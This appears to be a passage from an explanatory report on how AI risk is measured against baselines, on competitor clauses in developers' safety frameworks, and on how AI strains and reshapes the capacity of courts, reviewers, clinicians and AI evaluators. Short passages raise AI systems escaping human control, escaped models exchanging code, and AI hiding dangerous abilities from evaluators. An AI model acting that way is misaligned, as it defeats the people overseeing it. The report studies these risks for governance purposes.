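Absolute risk is the total risk, such as the chance that AI causes a catastrophe within the next year. Estimates of it from models of growth and AI development are very uncertain. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually asks a narrower question about marginal risk, which is the risk the model would add relative to a chosen baseline. The baseline may be a world without AI, an earlier year, the developer's previous model or a competitor's model.

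The measured added risk can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In the invented example below, 35% of novices who use a new AI model complete a dangerous laboratory task.

| Baseline | Novices who succeed at the baseline | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 25 points |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 12% | 23 points |
| Developer's previous model | 30% | 5 points |
| Best competing model | 34% | 1 point |

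A developer could truthfully report any of these increases, but a reader who didn't know the baseline couldn't tell whether the model was a serious danger or made almost no difference.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains why developers like marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so absolute risk is hard to quantify, but two models can be compared even when the absolute risk of each is uncertain. Other industries also use marginal risk. One principle in European transport regulation is that a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing ones. Comparison with a careless competitor is much less common. As Williams and colleagues point out, an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that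 another airline had killed more people.

### When marginal risk is the right measure

Marginal risk is the right measure for a single decision that won't affect what anyone else does. Suppose anyone can download the competing model in the table, and nobody can withdraw it. If the developer withholds the new model, novices will use the competing one and 34% will still succeed. Withholding the new model therefore prevents one success per hundred attempts rather than 25.

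This is a fixed-world analysis, because it holds every other developer's models and safeguards constant. It can also make a very dangerous project look harmless. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical virus laboratory so badly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and objects to excusing it on the grounds that other laboratories are dangerous too. One argument in the post's online discussion is that there are only three to ten leading AI developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total.

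An objection in the same discussion uses the case of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 99.2%. Without one of the developers it would be 96%, so each adds just 3.2 points, about a thirty-first of the total. In general, if a developer has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe and the others together have a chance *q*,

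marginal risk = *p*(1 − *q*).

A developer's marginal risk therefore shrinks as its competitors become more reckless. The three developers' marginal risks add up to 9.6 points, but stopping all three would remove 99.2 points. Each developer could correctly conclude that stopping alone would achieve little, while a government able to stop all three would need to know the combined effect.

### Ten releases that each add 5%

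A rule that works for one release can fail when developers apply it repeatedly. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk left by the last release. Ten releases that each add exactly 5% all pass, but together they increase the risk by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and fifteen such releases more than double it.

If the developer measured every increase from the original starting point, the second release would fail, with an increase of 10.25%. To keep the total increase over ten releases within 5%, each release could add only about 0.5%.

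The moving baseline also favours small steps. A developer who put all ten improvements into one model would fail the test badly but could pass by releasing them one at a time. Imprecise evaluations make this worse. If an evaluation can't detect increases smaller than 10%, each of the ten models will appear no more dangerous than the one before.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) divides baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for instance by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. They warn that a shift towards post-AI baselines could let every model look safe while the total risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers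 state their baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk when it becomes too high.

The drawback of a pre-AI baseline is that it doesn't show who is responsible for the increase. If ten different companies had each made one of the ten releases, the last company would report a 63% increase after adding only 5%. A developer can avoid both problems by reporting both figures.

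### Competitors' models as the baseline

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out their capability thresholds and safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Position in its 2025 framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
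| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security levels if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including models anyone can download |
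| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described conditions for reducing their own protections. Amazon is in the count on the weak basis that "existing tools" might include other companies' models. If Meta applies its test literally, the result is odd when two companies release equally capable models and a terrorist could use either. Neither model is critical, because the attack doesn't depend on that particular one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

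These provisions broadened over time. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the option to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", in consultation with governments. It adopted the wider version in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added theirs in 2025.

Anthropic's stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government for regulation. OpenAI reasoned that another developer's release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. It set four conditions for changing its safeguards: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, the safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's, and OpenAI must share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind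 argued that some measures have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

### When the total would stay the same

To use this reasoning correctly, a company has to show that a competitor's model is equally dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that adopting those weaker safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stronger protections while unsure whether its own model had crossed the threshold that required them. It would know even less about a competitor's model, and competitors may keep some safeguards secret.

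For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions:

- Criminals know that the competitor's model can help them. They may instead try a better-known model, and succeed only if its developer has lowered its safeguards.
- They can switch to the competitor's model easily. A model they have to download and run themselves may need expensive hardware.
- They gain nothing from using two poorly protected models together. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the models may have different strengths.

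Accidents follow a different pattern, since users don't seek out the model most likely to give them bad medical advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strong safeguards allow one serious accident a year per million users and weak ones allow ten. With 100 million users and strong safeguards everywhere, there are 100 accidents a year. If a company with 5% of the users weakens its safeguards, there are 145. If every other company then does the same, there are 1,000. So after the first company's change, the other companies' strong safeguards were still preventing 855 accidents a year.

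If AI systems might escape human control, each additional poorly protected model raises the chance that one will. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strengthen each other's harmful behaviour.

Relaxing safeguards can also reduce harm. Suppose a careful company has all 100 million users, but its strict safeguards annoy 20 million of them, who move to a careless competitor. The careful company's remaining users have 80 accidents and the competitor's have 200, for a total of 280. If slightly looser safeguards allowed two accidents per million users but kept every user, the total would be 200. With these numbers, relaxing is better if strict safeguards would drive away more than about 11% of users. A company can't use this argument honestly without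 evidence of how many users would leave, and it has a commercial interest in a high estimate.

### Sudden and gradual erosion

Williams and colleagues describe how safety standards could decline even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly. The decline could be sudden if one company abandons a safeguard and many others drop theirs at the same time to stay competitive. The least responsible company would then set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would keep its standards above that company's, but possibly only slightly.

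The decline could also be gradual. Each company makes a change that adds little risk, as in the ten-release example, and nobody tracks the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

Each company's decision changes the baseline for the next, which creates positive feedback. If one company's weaker safeguards directly raise risk by 5% and the feedback gain is 0.5, the final increase is 10%. Nobody has measured this gain, and Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that has lowered its safeguards in response to a competitor.

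Other pressures discourage companies from weakening their safeguards. A reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and a company that weakens a safeguard after recognising the danger may find it harder to defend itself in court. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine owner could say the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some countries would hold all of them liable.

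### Company policies in late 2026

Since that count, Anthropic has given marginal risk a more formal role, and OpenAI has begun to rewrite its framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's early policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The company replaced that approach in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on a web page updated on 2 December.

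Anthropic now presents the issue as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is a claim about feedback because it depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. Anthropic does not estimate that response.

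The policy has special rules for when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high but justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is small. The company must then publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is limited.

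These rules make gradual erosion easier to notice because readers should see the absolute risk as well as the marginal risk. But the policy has no numerical limit on total risk, and Anthropic decides for itself when the total is high.

Other commitments in the policy could produce feedback towards greater safety. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing an AI model that can automate AI research, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer has a significant lead. If all its leading competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will match or exceed their protections. It will also make a significant effort to match any competitor's major safety improvement that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, though not necessarily by delaying a release.

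The future of the competitor clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is less certain. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework as its Astra model neared the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. New monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, which gives some idea of how much computing a competitor could save by doing without it. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. Later that month, it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework for safety cases.

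OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers isolating models during research, testing and monitoring them in internal use, and preventing misuse after release. The company now monitors most internal and external use of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. These sources do not establish whether OpenAI would relax those measures if a competitor released a similar model without them. A competitor that uses a post-AI baseline can now compare its next model with Astra, which has reached the critical level, so the same capability will appear to add less risk.

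Some risk thresholds still use fixed baselines. In 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet European and Californian rules. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. But the lowest tiers in OpenAI's framework compare models with "publicly available" information and resources, which improve as other developers release stronger models.

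Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). In April 2026 it announced new capability levels for spotting less extreme risks earlier and a fuller description of its process. These changes did not include a new approach to competitors.

### The European code

The European Union's code of practice is ambiguous about when a company may compare its model with competitors' models. According to Williams and colleagues, the code appears to allow a company to consider openly available models when deciding how well to protect its own from theft. This makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model no better than one that is free to download. It is less clear whether a company may use the same reasoning to weaken safeguards against harmful use.

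The code also relaxes some requirements for models that compare well with others on safety. Companies normally need independent outside evaluators, but the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that a company with a "similarly safe or safer" model may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents. Here the baseline is a model that has met the standard, rather than the least careful competitor's model. Small differences in safety could still add up if each exempted model became the reference for the next. Regulators could prevent this by comparing every model with one that outside evaluators had tested.

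Another baseline in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) moves towards more safety. Companies accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least as good as the state of the art, so when one developer finds a better safeguard, the standard rises for the others.

### The disappearing comparison group

Even a developer who wants to use a pre-AI baseline may soon have trouble measuring it. Researchers measure uplift, the added ability that a model gives its users, by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Quantitative scenario models need similar information because they start from attacks made without useful AI.

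Jackson and colleagues warn that reliable data on attacks made without AI will become harder to obtain as criminals start using AI routinely, often in ways that investigators can't see. Public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped, even when other sources confirm that it did. Expert judgement can't fully replace the missing data, because experts also need real cases to calibrate their estimates.

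The first table shows how large the error could be. With no AI, 10% of novices succeed, and with the new model 35% do, so the true uplift is 25 points. If 80% of the comparison group use the developer's previous model, with which 30% succeed, the group's success rate rises to 26%. The measured uplift then falls to 9 points, about a third of the true figure, even though the new model is just as dangerous as before.

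Jackson and colleagues expect that researchers may eventually be able to estimate uplift only by testing recruited participants with and without AI. Researchers can take AI tools away from the comparison group, but they can't easily recreate how people worked in 2021. Participants who have relied on AI for years may do worse without it than people did before AI existed, which would make the uplift look too large. Tests of unaided people that researchers run and document now will therefore be useful later, as will stored copies of older models.

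### When better defences lower the risk

A fixed baseline can also make the present look more dangerous than it is, because AI can improve defences as well as attacks. OpenAI argues in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) that AI helps defenders find and repair software flaws, detect break-ins and respond to attacks on a previously impossible scale. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage. It also acknowledges that the same abilities help attackers steal credentials and exploit flaws.

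If defenders cut the remaining risk by 5% after each of the ten releases, the risk ends up about 2.5% below where it started, instead of 63% above. If they cut it by only 2% each time, it still rises by about 33%.

To measure the risk a new model adds, an assessor has to separate the model's effect from the effect of the defences. The table gives invented success rates for cyberattacks.

| Defences | Attackers use the old model | Attackers use the new model |
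|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 10% | 20% |
| This year's | 4% | 8% |

Over the year, attackers' success rate fell from 10% to 8%, even though they switched to a new model that doubles their chances. If the defences would have improved anyway, the rate without the new model would have been 4%, so the model's marginal risk is 4 points. But if defenders could improve only because they had the new model, the rate without it would have stayed at 10%, and releasing it reduced the risk by 2 points.

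If attackers get the new model before defenders have used it to repair their systems, the success rate first rises to 20%. Giving defenders early access could avoid this rise, provided they have enough people to make the repairs.

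## How AI changes the workload and skill of those who oversee it

Early access to a new AI model helps defenders only if they have enough people to repair the flaws it finds. Staffing also limits courts, regulators and the teams that test AI systems. Governance capacity is how much review, decision-making and enforcement institutions can do in a given time, and how well they do it. Oversight capacity is the part used to check and correct AI systems. Fixed-world analysis holds both constant, but AI can change them by creating more work, giving staff better tools and leaving people with less practice at working unaided.

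An institution can track its capacity with four numbers:

- Arrivals are the cases that come in each week.
- Cases handled are the cases it decides each week. Capacity is the most it could decide at a stated standard of care, so a quiet office handles fewer cases than its capacity.
- The error rate is the share of decisions that a careful second review would reverse.
- Delay is the time from a case's arrival to its decision.

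For oversight capacity, a case might be a new model awaiting tests, an accident report, or a suspicious-looking action by an AI agent. The most serious error is approving something dangerous.

### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

The simplest queue formula relates delay to spare capacity:

average time in the system = 1/(capacity − arrivals).

The time includes both waiting and handling. The table applies the formula to an office that can decide 100 cases a week.

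| Arrivals per week | Average time in the system | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks (a quarter of a working day) | 4 |
| 90 | 0.1 weeks (half a working day) | 9 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks (one working day) | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 100 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A 19% rise in arrivals, from 80 to 95, quadruples the time. At 100, the office has no slack to recover from a busy week, so the queue keeps growing. At 105, the queue grows by another 260 cases a year.

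The formula assumes that cases arrive at random, that handling times vary widely, and that staff take one case at a time. A real court has several stages and many judges, so these times would be far too short. But the steep rise near full capacity occurs under much broader conditions.

Longer cases have the same effect as more cases. If each case takes 25% more work, an office that could handle 100 cases a week can handle only 80, so it is at its limit when 80 arrive each week.

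Staff under pressure may also check less. Suppose this lets them decide up to 115 cases a week but raises their error rate from 5% to 8%. With 95 arrivals a week, the average time returns to 0.05 weeks, so the delay looks normal. But wrong decisions have risen from 4 to 7.6 a week, and some of those cases will return as appeals or new applications. If a fifth of all decisions came back, 80 new cases a week would become a total of 100, by the formula for a feedback gain of 0.2.

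### Surges in requests to governments

People now use chatbots to write complaints, benefit claims and requests for official documents. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) studied the effects on the offices that receive them. They define agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents.

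They first asked a language model to search 12 countries and 13 areas, such as tax, health and justice, for services that AI might be flooding with requests. This produced 2,288 candidates. They used further model calls to gather and criticise the evidence, and one of the researchers made the final decision on each case. A case qualified only if there was a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to make, evidence that requests had changed, and a statement by officials or a reputable outside source that AI was involved.

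Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions. Officials cited AI in 58 of them. In 87% of the cases, the cause was that AI made text easier to write, and people then submitted that text by hand. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, and both happened in half. In German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters were more than 4,000 pages long.

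The 84 cases don't show how common flooding is, because the search covered only positive examples. They don't prove that AI caused the surges either. Only 25 cases have yearly figures, and some of those figures started to rise before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The method also probably misses many cases. An official can recognise a chatbot's prose in a long letter but not in a form with tick boxes, which may also be why text generation dominates the list.

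Governments responded explicitly in 56% of the cases, often with little more than guidance on using AI. In 17% they made requests harder to submit, as when Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. In 25% they introduced AI tools of their own, such as software to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 15% they redesigned part of the service, always in a small way.

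Making requests harder to submit soon reduces how many arrive, but it can deter people who are poor or less used to computers, and it does little when requests become longer rather than more numerous. Redesigning a service can take years, so Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to fall back on fees and other barriers when a surge comes, though they think these would prevent an outright collapse. The strain so far has been moderate, and they think the most exposed services are those where a successful request is valuable and difficult paperwork used to keep numbers down, as with tax returns and court claims.

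Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, has reported a clearer loss of performance. The number of cases it receives each year rose from a little over 30,000 to about 40,000 in 2023–24 and 44,000 in 2024–25, and its president, Adam Hatcher, expected 50,000 to 55,000 in 2025–26. He said cases were taking longer despite efforts to add capacity, and that AI was the only reasonable explanation for most of the increase. Tomlinson and Meers, in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, take the warning seriously but don't think anyone has yet established how much of the rise is due to AI.

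### People without lawyers in American courts

The most detailed figures come from American federal courts, where people can bring a civil case without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined records of more than 4.5 million cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases in which someone represented themselves stayed at about 11% from 2005 to 2022, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Cases with lawyers on both sides grew by a much smaller percentage, so total filings were about 14% above their earlier average.

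Each case also produced more work. Courts log every motion, response, order and hearing as an entry in the case record. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before late 2022. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases rose by about 87%. Entries in cases with lawyers rose 23%, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

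Yet the cases took no longer to finish. The courts may have had spare capacity, or most of a case's length may consist of deadlines for the parties rather than waits for a judge. Judges may also have spent less time on each document, which could have lowered the quality of their work. Data on duration can't show whether it did, and Shah and Levy didn't measure quality. If the increase continues, the courts have few ways to handle more work. Only Congress can add judges, and current guidance forbids federal judges to use AI to draft opinions.

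Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Chatbots became available to everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparison group. Their evidence is that the increase followed two decades of stability, appeared in almost every state, and was strongest in cases with fairly standard paperwork, such as civil rights and consumer credit. It barely affected patent cases. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a case. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026.

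Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. In 2025 the federal government cut back its own enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving more people to sue for themselves. The response also notes that the self-represented share rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, a period of economic hardship that Shah and Levy describe as stable.

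Debt is a poor explanation for the recent rise, because people who fall behind on debts usually get sued, and nearly all the growth was in people who sue. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, while those with a self-represented defendant fell. Weaker federal enforcement may explain part of the 2025 jump, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the fiscal year ending in September 2024.

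Georgetown Law's doubts about AI detectors are more convincing. Some detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not include legal text. Their detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which suggests that false alarms are rare in this sample. But the archive Shah and Levy used contains relatively few complaints from people without lawyers, so the 18% figure doesn't show how many of those people used AI.

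The response also objects to calling these litigants a burden. Some of the new cases may come from people with good claims who could never afford a lawyer. Shah and Levy found that the share of cases ending in a settlement rose from about 20% to 23%, although judges also dismissed slightly more.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, found almost the same increase as Shah and Levy but worse results for AI users. Across about 2.8 million filings, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 11.33% to 16.94%. Complaints with signs of AI writing cited more legal sources and came disproportionately from first-time filers. Judges were more likely to dismiss these complaints, and the cases ended earlier. Shah and Levy may have missed this because they compared all self-represented cases before and after chatbots arrived, without separating those that used AI. A case that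 ends early takes less of a court's time, but a judge still has to read the complaint.

AI probably explains a substantial part of the increase, since no other explanation fits its timing, the types of case and the growth in plaintiffs equally well. The size of that part is unknown, but researchers could estimate it by offering AI help to a random half of the people who ask a court for advice about suing, and counting how many in each half file a case.

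### Twice as many papers for expert reviewers

Courts and benefits offices can train staff to handle routine cases. Reviewers of advanced research, like AI safety evaluators, are harder to find. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665.

According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or many more without new limits. Two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, had grown by 50% and 66% in a year. If STOC's 99 committee members shared the papers equally, each would have about 17, compared with 8 if there were 800 papers.

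STOC responded by restricting submissions and adding reviewing capacity. Each author may appear on at most five papers, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining the work. Reviewers may use AI if the authors consent, and STOC is exploring private AI tools for reviewers. For the 2026 conference, it had already offered authors automated feedback before they submitted, which can remove some mistakes before a reviewer sees them. It's too early to tell whether these measures will keep the quality of review from falling, because the committee won't announce its decisions until February 2027.

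### Whether people lose skill when they work with AI

Handling more cases is of limited use if reviewers become worse at spotting problems. The best evidence on this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that might become cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen, and researchers can then measure how often doctors find them with the software off.

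*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, AI was on for some days and off for others. The study covered 795 examinations from the three months before and 648 AI-free examinations from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

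The study didn't assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop in detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), who reviewed the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

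A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres, so the Polish and Norwegian percentages measure slightly different things.

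| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, experienced | 28.4% | Not part of the main comparison | 22.4% |
| Norwegian trial, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian trial, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate also looked higher after they had used AI than before, but that difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial provides little evidence about them individually.

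The two studies conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a final rate between about 23% and 31%. The trial found no evidence of a loss, but it can't rule out one nearly as large as in Poland. The conditions also differed, since the Polish doctors switched between working with and without AI from day to day, used different software, and may not have known that anyone would compare their unaided results.

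Doctors may lose skill because they search less actively when they expect software to alert them. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking growths. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, describes doctors improving over time. Some loss of skill is plausible, but these studies don't show that it is usual or how long it lasts.

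Patients can be better off with AI even if doctors lose skill. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of 795 patients, reported rates of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without. Some hospitals, however, including Zhou's, have found no benefit.

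Suppose, with round numbers close to these results, that doctors find growths in 30% of examinations before a hospital introduces AI, and afterwards in 38% with AI and 24% without it. The hospital then finds growths in more examinations than before only if doctors use AI in more than 43% of them. Below that share, patients would have been better off if the hospital had never introduced AI. The break-even share would be higher if some doctors in the trials had already lost skill, because their weaker unaided results would make AI look more helpful than it is.

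### When AI adds more capacity than work

AI can also sort cases by urgency, draft replies, test software and check other AI systems. Schmitz and colleagues think that government offices could handle far more cases if they used AI agents widely, since most official procedures are well documented. But most tools in the 84 cases they studied handled only one step, and the researchers didn't measure whether the tools worked. Laws in many places also restrict automated decisions. The evidence that AI can help government offices handle far more cases is therefore weaker than the evidence that requests are increasing.

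Under the queue formula, if AI doubles both arrivals and capacity, from 80 and 100 cases a week to 160 and 200, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion halves, because spare capacity also doubles. Capacity can even grow somewhat more slowly than arrivals without increasing that time. When arrivals double, an 80% increase in capacity leaves it unchanged, while a 70% increase doubles it.

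Anyone can start using a chatbot today, but an office may need a year to buy, test and get approval for its own system. If arrivals jump from 80 to 120 cases a week and capacity stays at 100 for a year, 1,040 cases pile up. Raising capacity to 150 then clears them in 35 weeks. Someone who assessed the office at a single point in those 20 months or so could see either a failing institution or a rapidly improving one, depending on when they looked.

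The net effect also depends on how much checking the AI needs. If an office with capacity for 100 cases a week receives 150, and an AI system settles half of them, staff have 75 cases left and the average time falls to 0.04 weeks. If the AI gets 4% of its 75 decisions wrong, it makes three errors a week. Suppose each recheck takes staff as long as a full case. If they recheck one in five of the AI's decisions, they catch 0.6 errors a week on average, and the average time rises to 0.1 weeks. If they recheck one in three, they are at full capacity again.

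An AI checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the people it works with. If human reviewers miss 20% of dangerous flaws and an AI reviewer misses 10%, together they miss 2%, provided their mistakes are unrelated. If the people also miss everything the AI misses, together they miss 10%. The share missed moves towards 10% when reviewers trust the AI and stop looking carefully. The same happens when one AI model both writes and reviews code, since it may miss flaws in its own work.

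### Evaluators and regulators of AI

When AI improves quickly, evaluators may discover a dangerous ability some time after a model has acquired it. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated this lag with data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take people. In the simulations, evaluators with limited budgets who carried on as usual were liable to fall well behind. Bova recommends METR's statistical method, which reduces the lag by fitting a curve to a model's results on tasks of many lengths. The simulations show that limited budgets can cause serious lags, but they don't measure how long the lags are today.

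A delay in evaluation matters more when AI is improving faster. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every six months, a three-month-old result understates their current ability by about 30%. If it doubles every three months, the same result understates it by half. Evaluators can therefore fall further behind even if they work as fast as before.

Outside evaluators also have little time. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that organisations such as METR test leading models before release through voluntary arrangements with developers, and that these organisations report getting days rather than weeks to do so. A court case stays open until a judge decides it, but a developer can usually release a model whether or not the evaluators have finished. Overload may therefore make evaluators'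 tests less thorough without causing any delay.

Schwab and colleagues also counted the public bodies that govern general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions, including the European Union, Britain, Japan and Brazil. They left out the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models. Of the 144 bodies they found, only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Governments created 31 of the 144 specifically for AI, and four of those have enforcement powers, including one that exists only in a Kenyan bill that has not passed.

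These counts don't measure capacity, because a regulator may have five staff or five hundred. Giving AI work to existing bodies also has advantages. About half of the 144 bodies can enforce rules, and financial supervisors already know the firms they deal with, so even their non-binding guidance influences those firms. But staff then have to divide their time between AI cases and their other work, and they may know little about the most advanced models.

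A short queue can also mean that nobody is reporting problems. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions impose no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Schwab and colleagues found 127 bans on particular AI uses, abilities or outcomes, and 56% of them don't specify who would notice a violation. Meanwhile, incidents in one public database rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If governments introduced stronger reporting duties, their regulators would look busier and slower at first, even as oversight improved.

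The evidence from courts and benefits offices applies only partly to the oversight of frontier AI. Backlogs grow wherever cases arrive faster than people can review them, and AI can produce code, reports and records of agents' actions far faster than people can read them. Governments that are slow to expand a benefits office will probably also be slow to expand an AI regulator. But the size of the increase in caseloads doesn't carry over, because courts receive cases from millions of people and can't turn most of them away, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. A government could require those companies to wait for approval or to pay for more evaluators.

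The results on skill are even harder to apply to AI oversight. A laboratory can confirm whether a doctor has found an adenoma, but evaluators often have no such test for whether an AI system is hiding a dangerous ability. None of the studies of courts, conferences or colonoscopy measured how well people oversee frontier AI. Evaluation teams could start to measure this by planting known flaws in some of the systems they test and recording how many their staff find with and without AI help.

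## Whether institutions keep control of AI as it spreads

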